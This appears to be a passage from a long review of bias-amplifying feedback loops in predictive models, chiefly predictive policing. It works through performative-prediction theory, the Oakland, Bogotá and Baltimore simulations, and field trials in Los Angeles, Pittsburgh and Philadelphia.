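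An analyst who sees a recorded rate of 80 per cent and does not know c can conclude only that the true rate is between 0 and 80 per cent. In the example of 1,000 people, the overall rate could then be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. Retraining also stops correcting overestimates. If half the false alarms in the north of the city stay hidden, its recorded rate is 75 per cent, so retraining raises the model's estimate from 60 per cent instead of lowering it to 50.

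Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study the extreme case, in which the model's own output enters the file as a label. Their example is a program that tags photographs. Some users accept its tags and post them online, where the developer later collects them as training data. In each round, the file gains m labels from people and k from the model. Let δ be the most by which a model's output can exaggerate a bias in the file it was trained on. Taori and Hashimoto prove that, if δ does not grow as the file does, the model's bias can never exceed the original bias by more than

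(m + k)/m · δ

Suppose every model adds exactly δ to the excess bias in the file it learns from, and let b be that excess once the file has settled. The model's k labels then have an excess of b + δ and the m labels from people have none, so b = k(b + δ)/(m + k). Solving this gives b = kδ/m, and the model's own excess is b + δ = δ(m + k)/m, which is the limit above. The limit is 2δ if people supply half the new labels and 10δ if they supply a tenth, and it grows without bound as their share approaches zero.

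How much a model exaggerates an imbalance in its training data depends on how it handles uncertain cases. Suppose a model is trained on hospital photographs of women, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two. If the model always chooses the most likely label, it will tag every new picture "nurse". If it chooses at random in the same proportions as the training photographs, it will tag two thirds of new pictures "nurse" and preserve the original balance.

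One experiment used photographs of activities that the data set associated with women. Of the original labels, 70 per cent were female, but the first model predicted "female" 90 per cent of the time. After 16 rounds, it did so 97 per cent of the time when the model supplied four fifths of the new labels, and 95 per cent when it supplied half. On the simpler task of recognising animals and objects, the bias grew by less than one percentage point over 90 rounds. Accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.4 points over those rounds, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have seen steady improvement.

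The theorem gives an upper bound on bias, and the actual bias may be lower. It also requires the independent labels to come from the whole original population, so it does not apply when police double-check only the people at the top of a ranking, however careful the checks are.

### When predictions change the outcome

So far, the outcomes have been fixed and the difficulty has been seeing them. Predictions can also change outcomes, as when a patrol deters a burglary. Besides the individual, ML model and outcome loops already described, the classification by Pagan and colleagues includes sampling and feature loops, and it links each of the five to a type of bias:

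| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Students from a group with low admission rates stop applying | Representation |
| Individual | People's actual characteristics | Recommended articles change a reader's opinions | Historical |
| Feature | The recorded inputs | Repaying a loan raises a credit score | Measurement |
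| ML model | Which cases join the training data | Police register crime only where they patrol | Representation |
| Outcome | The result, before anyone observes it | A high interest rate makes default more likely | Measurement |

Representation bias means that the data do not match the population. Measurement bias means that the recorded values are poorer proxies for some groups than for others. With historical bias, the data are accurate but reflect inequalities that earlier decisions helped to create. Several loops can operate at once, and lending may involve all five. Pagan and colleagues also warn against equating stability with success, since a feedback loop can settle into a biased steady state.

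Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a mathematical framework for predictions that influence the data. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that appear once the model is in use, and ℓ for its loss, a measure of error. They define two kinds of model:

- A performatively stable model has the lowest average loss on D(θ_stable), the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
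- A performatively optimal model has the lowest average loss when each candidate model is judged on the data that it would produce.

The test for stability compares models on fixed data, while the test for optimality lets the data change with the model.

Their biased-coin example translates easily to policing. Suppose a city has equal numbers of busy and quiet places. When the forecast is 50 per cent everywhere, officers record an incident on 70 per cent of shifts in busy places and 30 per cent in quiet ones. The model forecasts 50 per cent plus θ for busy places and minus θ for quiet ones. High forecasts make officers more vigilant and low ones make them less so, which raises the recorded rate in busy places and lowers it in quiet ones by a fifth of θ.

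If the department starts with the neutral forecast and keeps retraining, its forecast for busy places rises from 50 per cent to 70, then 74, then 74.8, and settles at 75. Officers then record an incident on 75 per cent of shifts there. The forecast matches the records exactly, although the forecast itself causes five points of that rate.

The optimal model, meaning the one with the smallest prediction error, forecasts 83.3 per cent for busy places. Its average squared error is 0.1833, compared with 0.1875 for the stable model. The recorded rate under the optimal model is only 76.7 per cent, so its forecasts are too high, but they push outcomes further from 50 per cent, which makes those outcomes easier to predict. In this example, the optimal model therefore distorts the records more than the stable one does.

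### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data: the most by which their distribution can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, or how sharply the error grows as the parameters move away from the best fit.
- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

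Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if that number is below 1. In the policing example, each round reduces the distance to a fifth of what it was. If the number is 1 or more, retraining may never settle on a stable model. Stable and optimal models are also close together when the model has only a weak influence on the data, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that they can otherwise be far apart.

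The condition assumes that a small change in the model produces a small change in the data, which is often false when people act on a cut-off. Suppose police patrol a place whenever its forecast chance of crime is at least 50 per cent, and that a patrol prevents all crime there, but a crime always occurs without one. A high forecast brings a patrol and no crime, so retraining lowers the forecast to zero. The patrol then stays away, a crime occurs, and retraining raises the forecast to 100 per cent. Perdomo and colleagues use the same mathematics to show that a stable model may not exist. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) also covers such self-negating predictions, and looks for prediction rules that give valid forecasts even though they influence outcomes.

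Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, avoid the problem by choosing at random from several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces. They prove that, for convex losses, a developer can always find an approximately stable mixture, even when decisions follow a cut-off. The number of models the developer must try grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and only slowly with the precision required. Finding a single stable model can be PPAD-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

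In the patrol example, an approximately stable mixture forecasts exactly 50 per cent on half the days and slightly less on the others, so crime occurs on half the days. Patrolling every day would prevent all of it, but a model that forecast crime each day would then always look wrong. Stable predictions do not show that the policy based on them is good.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies models that strongly influence the outcomes they predict. In the basic version, the average outcome is a fixed signal plus β times the prediction, where β now measures the strength of the feedback. If β is between −1 and 1, retraining converges to the signal divided by 1 − β. For example, if two districts have signals of 2 and 1 and β is 0.5, the predictions settle at 4 and 2, which are twice as high as they should be but in the correct ratio. At a β of 1, no stable prediction exists.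 Hardt proves that penalizing large predictions makes retraining converge for any positive β and preserves the ratio.

This is encouraging for rankings only if feedback is equally strong everywhere. Suppose both districts have a signal of 2, but β is 0.5 in one and 0.2 in the other, perhaps because officers respond more to a high forecast in the first. Under Hardt's formula for uneven feedback, the predictions settle at 4 and 2.5, even though the districts have the same signal. The results also require every kind of case to keep appearing in the data, which doesn't happen when police never visit the places with low forecasts.

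### Combining the two problems

Most theory on performative prediction assumes that the developer sees complete data after deploying each model. Valdrighi and colleagues instead study a lender whose model both influences applicants and determines whose outcomes the lender sees. Their method uses actual results for accepted applicants and, for rejected ones, a pessimistic estimate of the loss based on limits for each person's chance of repaying. They prove that this keeps retraining within a bounded distance of the stable model that complete data would have produced. The bound is tighter when the lender accepts more people or has narrower limits for the rest.

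They tested the method in a simulated lending market based on American credit scores, with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each. It came closer to the full-data model than the alternatives did. A method that reused data from earlier rounds performed almost the same as one trained only on the latest accepted applicants, so a longer history of the same kind of decision did not make up for the missing outcomes.

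In the main experiments, the researchers gave the method a limit on how quickly repayment rates could change between similar applicants. A real lender would not know this limit and could not work it out from accepted applicants alone. In another experiment, the researchers estimated it from a small group of applicants whom the lender had accepted at random.

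## Simulations with real crime data

Several research groups have tested policing algorithms on crime records or survey figures from real cities, using simulated patrols. The starting data are more realistic than in the urn and retraining examples, which use invented cities, but the researchers still have to assume how often an officer discovers a crime, and much of the outcome depends on that assumption.

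### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared a map of the drug crimes that police recorded in Oakland, California, in 2010 with a map of where drug users probably lived. They made the second map by combining the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a computer-generated list of residents that matches the city's demographics.

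Police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes, as in other areas. In the survey-based estimates, the rate of drug use was fairly even across the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published ETAS algorithm on the police records and noted which squares of the city it flagged each day of 2011. Police following the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate. Estimated drug use was about the same in all groups.

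This disparity is inherited bias, because the simulated patrols had not yet added any records to the file. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac ran the year again and added 20 per cent to the number of crimes observed in each flagged square, so that the extra records affected later forecasts. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, instead describes the rule as a 20 per cent chance of discovering additional crimes. Compared with the run without extra records, the gap between predicted crime in the flagged squares and predicted crime elsewhere kept widening. The article describes the algorithm as "increasingly confident" that most crime was in the places it had flagged.

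The 20 per cent figure was an assumption, not an estimate of what Oakland's officers would find. It also produces a fairly weak feedback loop, because squares that the algorithm does not flag keep all their original records, and a square that it flags every day ends up with 1.2 times its original number. In the urn model without public reports, a district that no officer visits adds no records.

Oakland's police were not using PredPol at the time. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that investigates technology, notes that the study "did not involve actual predictions" sold to a police department. Independent tests of such predictions were rare because the companies selling them had not published their raw data.

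### Objections and replies

PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crime. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, explained in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that officers may enforce drug laws selectively in different neighbourhoods. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the researchers chose drug crime because health surveys provide an independent measure of it. Lum added that the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, was running a forecasting contest that included drug crime. Isaac also cites emails from 2012 and 2013 in which a PredPol lobbyist told San Francisco's police that the company could predict drug crime.

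These replies show that there was interest in forecasting drug crime and that someone acting for PredPol had offered to do it, but not that burglary forecasts would have produced the same disparity. MacDonald accepts that drug records depend on enforcement, which is the point of the two Oakland maps.

Critics also objected that PredPol uses crime reports, not arrests. Lum replied that the article had simplified its description of the data. The Oakland file was "very similar" to the data PredPol uses, according to Lum, because it contained all recorded drug incidents, including those that did not lead to an arrest or citation. But drug records depend more on patrols than burglary records do, even if the two files are similar in form. Lum also replied that residents' reports can themselves be unrepresentative, which the Bogotá simulation below examines.

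Another objection was that people do not always use drugs where they live. Lum cited research suggesting that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social venues, and noted that roughly 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession rather than dealing. However, police can see drugs more easily on the street than in a home, so some of the difference between the maps may reflect where drug use is visible. The survey-based map also relies on national data, and could miss a neighbourhood where drug use is unusually common for its demographics.

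As Lum pointed out, the feedback result does not depend on the map of drug users, because adding records to flagged squares raises their forecasts no matter where drug use takes place. For the same reason, the result cannot show how many extra crimes real patrols would record.

### Unequal reporting in Bogotá

Akpinar and colleagues simulated a system that learns only from victims' reports, with no patrols. They used a 2014 survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce, which asked roughly 10,000 residents of the city's 19 urban districts whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Across districts, 5 to 18 per cent of residents had been victims within a six-month period, and 13 to 33 per cent of those victims had reported the crime.

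The survey provided rates but no list of crimes, so the researchers generated one:

1. They simulated six years of crimes with an ETAS-type process.
2. They removed crimes at random until each district had the number that its population and victimisation rate implied.
3. They made a second file by keeping each crime with a probability equal to its district's reporting rate.

They fitted one model to the complete file and another to the reported crimes. On each of 189 days, each model chose 50 one-kilometre squares as hotspots, about 5.7 per cent of the city's area. The researchers repeated the procedure 50 times.

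The model with complete data chose about the right number of hotspots in every district. With reported crimes alone, the model chose only 20.4 per cent of the correct number in Usaquén, where 13 per cent of victims report, and 126.1 per cent in Kennedy, where 28 per cent do. In Kennedy, that meant an average of 3.3 hotspots too many per day.

A square in Usaquén needs about 2.2 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to generate the same number of reports. In the simulation, the lowest true crime rate that made a square a hotspot averaged 0.62 crimes a day in Usaquén and 0.27 in Kennedy, a similar ratio of 2.3. In Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with little reporting, the average was 0.73.

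The errors did not follow income in any simple way. Usaquén is one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, but the poor district of Ciudad Bolívar also had a below-average reporting rate, at 17 per cent. The researchers warn that the pattern could differ in a city where reporting follows income or race more closely.

**Correcting for reporting rates.** Akpinar and colleagues tried to correct the forecasts by dividing each one by the district's reporting rate. Most districts then received closer to the right number of hotspots, but the model often chose the wrong squares within them. In a district where 20 per cent of crimes are reported, the correction multiplies every forecast by five. It adds nothing for unreported crimes in a square where, by chance, nobody reported any, but it counts a chance extra report in another square five times. Choosing the right squares would require a separate reporting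 rate for each one, and therefore representative surveys in hundreds of small areas.

Surveys also usually record where victims live, not where the crime happened. Even when a crime is reported, the police may not record it. Wu and Frias-Martinez cite research in Kensington that found police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from white working-class residents, while racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes.

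*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares an area's reporting profile with those of areas that have similar crime records, but does not try to estimate how much crime is missing from the records. An auditor could use an unusual profile to decide where to investigate, although the comparison may miss under-reporting that all the similar areas share.

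### Whether the data or the model causes the bias

Akpinar and colleagues attributed the problem to the data. When they replaced the ETAS-type model with a simple moving average of past crimes, the errors were similar, which suggests that the choice between these two models matters little. But both models give more weight to recent crimes in or near the same square, so the test is weaker evidence about models that work differently.

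Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing*, argue that the ETAS model can create a biased feedback loop even without biased data. ETAS is based on the theory that one crime makes another more likely nearby. To test the model where that theory is false, they placed simulated crimes at random on a grid of 1,600 squares, so every square was equally dangerous. ETAS then made daily forecasts, and police were more likely to record a crime if it happened in a square with a higher forecast. By day 48, the squares had split into two groups, one with many recorded crimes and one with few, although the true crimes were still random. In some runs, the loop was visible by day 10.

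The researchers also ran the algorithm in a simulation where police recorded no crimes. The algorithm correctly treated the random crimes as background, and no loop formed. They concluded that the reinforcement came from "the police dispatch informed by PredPol". This weakens the claim that the model alone is at fault, since the model produced hotspots only when its forecasts influenced the records.

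*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* makes the related criticism that removing police recording changed the data that entered the model, not the model itself. It also suggests that limited police resources may have caused the hotspots, because it interprets the simulation as sending officers to only ten regions. Chapman and colleagues describe a different rule, in which each square gets the background recording rate plus an increase that depends on how many standard deviations its forecast is above or below the average. The increase is zero at two standard deviations below the average and reaches its maximum at two above.

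Such a rule magnifies chance differences. Suppose the average forecast is 10 crimes and the standard deviation is 0.1. A square with a forecast of 10.2 gets the maximum increase and a square with 9.8 gets none, although their forecasts differ by only 4 per cent. If the rule depended on the size of the forecasts, the two squares would get almost the same increase. The loop on random data may therefore result as much from the recording rule as from the earthquake model. Chapman and colleagues found that squares did not separate when they raised the background rate and lowered the maximum.

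The loop was also less clear with realistic numbers of crimes. One of the random runs had 16,000 crimes a day, or ten per square. The researchers also built a data set from English police records, which they call Kent-like, although the area they analysed was Hackney, a London borough. With far fewer crimes in these records, the loop was weaker, the fitted model did not converge, and recorded crime correlated little with true crime. The researchers write that the results seem "inconclusive" about feedback, but the results do give a reason to doubt that the software works well in places with little crime.

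In Akpinar and colleagues' study, Bogotá's crime records are biased without a feedback loop, whereas Chapman and colleagues' random-crime simulation produces a loop from fair records. Chapman and colleagues did not test whether another model avoids the loop under the same recording rule, so their results don't show that ETAS in particular causes it. The urn model, which has no aftershocks, also produces a loop from fair records.

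### Three algorithms in Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* compared PredPol's ETAS model with hot-spot mapping, a simpler method that many police departments already used. The mapping used kernel density estimation (KDE), which places a smooth hill on the map at each past crime and adds the hills together, so the highest points are where crimes cluster. A short-term version used one month of records, and a long-term version used a year of records to match the amount PredPol received.

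The researchers prepared 207,447 crime records from 2019 to 2022, but the simulation covers only 300 days, starting on 1 January 2019. The algorithms began with the crimes of the previous year, all of which the researchers treated as known to the police. On each simulated day:

1. The algorithm assigned officers to neighbourhoods.
2. The program took the crimes in Baltimore's file for that day. If a neighbourhood had k officers, they detected each crime there with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.5)^k. That is 50 per cent for one officer, 75 per cent for two and zero for none.
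3. In half the settings, residents also reported each crime with a probability of 0.4, wherever it happened. The researchers calculated this figure from national reporting rates for different types of crime.
4. Detected and reported crimes joined the file for the next day's forecast.

The researchers varied the number of officers (40 or 400), whether they included residents' reports, and whether they used all crimes or only aggravated assaults. They ran each of the eight combinations 20 times and averaged the results.

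PredPol did well on average. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods' average share of officers in five settings, and the smallest gap in share of officers relative to share of crime in six. It spread officers most evenly across neighbourhoods in six settings, while short-term KDE spread them least evenly in all eight.

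However, its performance relative to hot-spot mapping worsened during the simulation. On the last day, long-term KDE was the most accurate algorithm in six settings. The table counts the settings in which each type of inequality tended to grow:

| Inequality that grew over 300 days | PredPol | Short-term KDE | Long-term KDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
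| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, relative to crime | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Between Black and White neighbourhoods, in average police share | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Inequality also grew fastest under PredPol by most measures, though racial police share changed faster under short-term KDE in five settings. Change was usually slowest under long-term KDE. One likely reason is that a year of old records outweighs a few weeks of new ones, as in an urn that starts with many balls. PredPol had the same history, but its aftershock term gives extra weight to recent records, which depend on the simulated patrols. The paper warns that the ranking could change in a longer simulation, so the 300-day averages are weak evidence for a department that plans to use such software for years.

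The direction of the bias depended on which crimes the algorithms used. When they used all crimes, patrols drifted towards White neighbourhoods, as described earlier, and PredPol gave more than their share of officers to places including Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods. Even with the drift towards White neighbourhoods, Black neighbourhoods had more police on average in most of the simulations.

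The racial gap sometimes narrowed, and each time patrols were shifting towards the group that had fewer police at the start. The gap could therefore close and then reopen in the other direction, and a simulation that stopped in between would appear to show a fairer system.

The paper concludes that both the data and the model matter, since changing either changed the results. The comparison between models supports this better than the comparison between crime types. Assaults may happen in different places from other crimes, so a shift in patrols does not prove that police recorded one type less fairly.

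The simulation treats Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes. If police had recorded too much crime in one neighbourhood or too little in another, the fairness measures would count that error as a real difference in crime. The finding about White neighbourhoods therefore does not contradict the Oakland study, which compared patrols with an estimate from a non-police source. The researchers also used the same reporting probability everywhere, which excludes the distortion found in Bogotá, and assumed that patrols do not deter crime.

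### How the detection rules affect the results

*FairSense* added patrols to the Bogotá simulation and varied the detection rule. Simulated police discovered 80 to 100 per cent of incidents near predicted hotspots and 20 to 50 per cent elsewhere. It also varied the size of the area around a hotspot, which gave 105 settings and 2,304 simulated histories.

On average, the measure of unequal policing between districts rose from 0.7 per cent at the start to 21.5 per cent at the end. The discovery rate outside hotspots explained 69 per cent of the variation in how much inequality grew, and higher rates there reduced inequality. The discovery rate near hotspots explained about 5 per cent, and higher rates there increased inequality.

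The difference between 69 and 5 per cent partly reflects the ranges that the researchers chose. The rate outside hotspots could vary by a factor of 2.5, and the rate near them by only 1.25. If inequality depended only on the logarithm of the ratio between the two rates, these ranges alone would make the outside rate explain about 15 times as much variation, which is close to what the simulation found. It may still be good advice for a department to concentrate on learning about neglected places, but the difference is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

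*FairSense* does not validate its results against a real police department. That would require deploying the system in every setting, which the paper calls extremely challenging and ethically questionable. It notes instead that its conclusions agree with those of Ensign and colleagues. Both models assume that police discover more crime where the forecast sends them, so their agreement supports the logic of the feedback loop but is not evidence of how much crime real patrols discover.

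To compare the detection rules on a common scale, suppose two districts have the same amount of crime and the only patrol always goes to the one with more records. If a crime is recorded with probability a in the district without a patrol and b in the district with one, the patrolled district's share of new records is b/(a + b). For Oakland, where the rule adds 20 per cent to existing records, only the ratio of b to a matters.

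| Detection rule | Without a patrol | With a patrol | Patrolled district's share of new records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | Existing records | 20% more | 55% |
| *FairSense*, smallest difference | 50% | 80% | 62% |
| Baltimore with reports, one officer | 40% | 70% | 64% |
| *FairSense*, largest difference | 20% | 100% | 83% |
| Baltimore without reports, one officer | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The correct share is 50 per cent in every row. If Kennedy and Usaquén were equally dangerous and had no patrols, their reporting rates alone would give Kennedy 68 per cent of the records. That error is larger than the error in three of the five rows, so unequal reporting could matter more than feedback in a system that uses victims' reports.

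The Baltimore simulation assumes that one officer detects half the crimes in a neighbourhood, which is probably much too high for ordinary crime. As noted earlier, the public reports 80 crimes for every 6 that officers discover, so if residents report 40 per cent of all crimes, officers discover only about 3 per cent, averaged over places with and without patrols. Even if a patrol discovered 10 per cent, the patrolled district's share in this calculation would be 53 per cent.

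If nobody reports drug offences, all new records of them come from the patrolled district, even when the detection rate is low. A low rate then makes the file grow more slowly, but it does not weaken the loop as it does for reported crimes.

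## Field trials and deployment records in policing

The simulations had to rely on an assumption about how a patrol changes police records, which field data can test. A complete feedback loop has three steps: a forecast changes where officers go, their presence changes what they record, and those records change later forecasts. None of the trials and deployment records below covers all three steps in one city.

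### The Los Angeles trial

The best-known evidence on arrests comes from the randomised trial that produced the ETAS accuracy figures quoted earlier. Between November 2011 and January 2013, the trial ran for 172 days in the Foothill division of the Los Angeles police, 167 days in North Hollywood and 239 in Southwest. Each day, an analyst and the algorithm separately marked twenty boxes on a map, and officers received one of the two maps at random. The officers were not supposed to know which map they had, and they patrolled the boxes when they had spare time. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and burglary from vehicles.

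At average patrol time, crime fell by 7.4 per cent with the algorithm's maps and 3.5 per cent with the analysts' maps, but these estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm prevented more crime. Brantingham and colleagues then compared arrests for all types of crime. In the table, the first figure is for days with the analysts' maps and the second is for days with the algorithm's.

| | Foothill | North Hollywood | Southwest |
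|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the whole division | 1,016 / 1,092 | 1,614 / 1,531 | 2,840 / 2,702 |
| Black share of those arrests | 11.5% / 10.8% | 14.9% / 14.9% | 66.4% / 67.3% |
| Latino share of those arrests | 68.9% / 69.2% | 57.4% / 57.5% | 29.7% / 30.0% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 33 / 61 | 34 / 57 | 102 / 208 |
| Recorded crimes inside the boxes | 221 / 714 | 485 / 1,021 | 993 / 1,937 |
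| Arrests per 100 crimes in the boxes | 14.9 / 8.5 | 7.0 / 5.6 | 10.3 / 10.7 |

The counts cover Black, Latino and white people. North Hollywood had fewer algorithm days than analyst days, so the researchers scaled its algorithm figures up to match.

The ethnic mix of arrests across whole divisions hardly changed on algorithm days. Based on the published counts and allowing for differences between divisions, the Black share was an estimated 0.3 percentage points higher, give or take 1.6 points. However, about 94 per cent of the arrests on those days took place outside the boxes, where the map probably had little influence. Inside the boxes, the same calculation gives a Black share about 6 points higher, give or take 8. The researchers found no statistically significant difference there either, but about 500 arrests are too few to rule out a substantial one.

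Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on algorithm days, and recorded crimes roughly doubled or rose even more, so arrests per crime were similar in two divisions and lower in Foothill. Brantingham and colleagues suggest that arrests rose because the algorithm was better at finding places with a lot of crime. Their explanation is plausible, but the ratio of arrests to crimes is a poor test for feedback. Suppose a box has 100 recorded crimes and 10 arrests, and extra patrolling adds 20 crimes and 2 arrests. Recorded crime has grown by a fifth, but the ratio is still 10 arrests per 100 crimes.

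The extra arrests do not demonstrate a feedback loop. Officers patrolled the boxes on both maps, so the trial compares two ways of choosing where to patrol and cannot show what would happen in the same place without a patrol. An arrest for drug possession would have raised a box's forecast in a system trained on arrests, but this algorithm learned from reported property crimes, so such an arrest did not raise the forecast.

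Assigning maps by day works well for measuring immediate effects, but it cannot detect a slow feedback loop. If a patrol on an algorithm day produces an extra crime record, both the software and the analyst can use that record on later days. Any gradual drift therefore affects algorithm days and analyst days alike, and comparing them cancels it out. The trial in each division was also shorter than the 365 days of records that the software used to estimate background rates. To detect a slow loop, a police force would have to assign whole divisions to one method for several years and keep separate records for each.

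Isaac identifies two of the authors, Brantingham and Mohler, as co-founders of PredPol, which gave them a commercial interest in the result, but the authors published the counts, so others can check their conclusions. They note that they could not measure stops and searches that ended without an arrest, or tell whether arrests were already biased under both methods. They write that "pessimism may be warranted" about systems that use arrests or discretionary offences as data.

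### A natural experiment with undelivered boxes

Jabri (2021), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied boxes that the software chose but officers never received, a comparison that the Los Angeles trial lacked. The data come from an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million people, where PredPol picked 24 boxes per district for each shift. Until 20 November 2019, it based the daytime boxes on aggravated assaults, car burglaries, vehicle thefts, robberies and calls about shots fired. The police then added residential and commercial burglaries, which moved some of the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, but officers no longer saw them.

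Jabri compared the old set of boxes before the change, when officers received them, with the old set afterwards, when officers no longer did. The analysis allowed for each box's usual level of crime, its recent crimes and any overlap with the new set. It covered about 2.35 million combinations of box and shift.

| Outcome, per 1,000 boxes per shift | Effect of delivering the boxes | 95% margin of error | Average in predicted boxes |
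|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crimes | −2.9 | ±2.9 | 9.3 |
| Calls about shots fired | +0.58 | ±0.51 | 0.49 |
| Traffic incidents | +0.78 | ±0.84 | 1.7 |

The fall in serious crime is about 30 per cent of the average, but it is only just statistically significant. Crime did not seem to move to neighbouring boxes, because the total for each box and its eight neighbours also fell, by 4.8 crimes per 1,000. As a check, Jabri compared boxes just above the software's cut-off with boxes just below it, and found a larger reduction of about 5 crimes per 1,000. PredPol's risk scores were not available for this comparison, so Jabri estimated them with a neural network. The increase in traffic incidents is less certain, since its margin of error includes zero.

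The jurisdiction did not track its patrol cars, so these figures measure the effect of assigning officers a box, whether or not they went there. Jabri interprets the rise in calls about shots fired as a sign that they did. Officers may have heard shots themselves, or residents may have been more willing to call with police nearby.

Timing is another weakness, because officers received the old boxes mainly in summer and autumn, while the undelivered boxes date from late autumn and winter. Jabri allowed for changes that affected a whole district on a given date. But if crime was more concentrated in the highest-ranked boxes in winter for some other reason, the method would wrongly attribute the difference to the patrols. The police official in charge of PredPol told Jabri that the change in crime types was random, which makes deliberate timing unlikely but does not remove the effect of the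 seasons.

**Arrests by race.** Jabri divided the change in each group's arrests by the number of arrests that would probably have happened without the delivered boxes. For serious violent crime, arrests of white people fell, while arrests of Black people showed no detectable change. This difference was statistically significant only when the analysis included the surrounding boxes. For traffic incidents, arrests of Black people appeared to rise, and the effect on their arrests was disproportionately large. There was no clear racial difference for serious property crime.

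In a later draft, Jabri (2023) describes the results as consistent with officers enforcing the law more unequally inside predicted boxes. Another possible explanation for the violent crime results is that patrols deterred white offenders more than Black ones. Jabri's results do not contradict the Los Angeles trial, in which officers patrolled the boxes on both maps.

### Why the direction depends on crime type

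Jabri concludes that the direction of the feedback loop depends on which crimes the model uses. Patrols reduce recorded crime when they deter offences that the public would otherwise report. They increase records of offences that officers rarely learn about unless they are present, such as traffic violations.

If two places have the same underlying level of crime and only one is patrolled, Jabri's estimates imply that the patrolled place would supply about 41 per cent of the new records of serious crime and about 59 per cent of the new traffic records. A model retrained on the serious crime records would start to favour the unpatrolled place, while one retrained on the traffic records would send the patrol back to the same place. In the Oakland simulation, the equivalent share for the patrolled place was 55 per cent.

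Delivering a box reduced some of the records that PredPol used in Jabri's jurisdiction and increased others. Serious crime fell by 2.9 incidents per 1,000 boxes, while calls about shots fired rose by about 0.6. If each record counted equally, the total would fall by about 2.3, and the model would tend to move patrols elsewhere. A model trained only on shots-fired calls would instead have tended to send patrols back to the same places. The net figure is a rough estimate because Jabri's measure of serious crime includes residential and commercial burglaries, which the old model did not use.

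Deterrence prevents a runaway feedback loop, but the records are still misleading. A patrolled place with little recorded crime may be safe even without the patrol, or only while officers are there. A model without data on where officers went cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Deterrence and statistical power

Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill (2020), in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime*, tested hot spot patrols in Pittsburgh for a year. They split each of the city's six police zones in half and switched the treated half every week. Officers received predicted hot spots only for the treated half, and the hot spots in the other half served as the comparison. Officers patrolled between their other duties and made about 13 patrols a week in each treated hot spot and about two in each untreated one.

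The treated hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes, a drop of 25.3 per cent, which implies about 71 crimes compared with 95. A simple comparison of the totals falls just short of statistical significance. The paper's stronger evidence is a regression in which crime fell as the number of patrols rose. Officers chose how often to patrol each hot spot, so the number of patrols was not random, but the researchers found no sign that officers favoured more or less violent ones. Foot patrols reduced crime, while car patrols had no detectable benefit. In the temporary hot spots, the drop of a third was only five crimes.

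Fitzpatrick and colleagues chose violent crimes partly because reports of them depend less on whether police are present, which makes feedback less likely. The patrols also appear to have created few new records. Of the four arrests mentioned earlier, two were for minor drug offences that officers saw and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. Under Pittsburgh's policy, officers were to talk to residents and avoid zero-tolerance enforcement. A force that stops and searches more people could produce far more records from the same number of patrols.

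*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 20 police districts to four conditions. Officers in one group worked as usual, those in another learned at roll-call which map squares had been predicted to have crime, and the other two groups also had a dedicated car, either marked or unmarked. Property crime was 31 per cent lower with marked cars, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 73 per cent lower to 78 per cent higher. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), Ratcliffe said the reduction came to three crimes over three months in three patrolled squares.

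A range that wide includes both strong deterrence and strong feedback. A trial needs about 430 crimes in its comparison areas to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent increase in records, the size assumed in the Oakland simulation, even if the districts are otherwise identical. The five control districts in Philadelphia had 68 property crimes in their predicted areas in three months. At that rate, the trial would have needed more than a year and a half to reach 430. The control districts had only 24 violent crimes in their predicted areas.

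The Philadelphia software also varied its choice among the highest-ranked squares, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same place was boring. This may have spread the patrols slightly, but the police learned nothing from it about squares with low forecasts.

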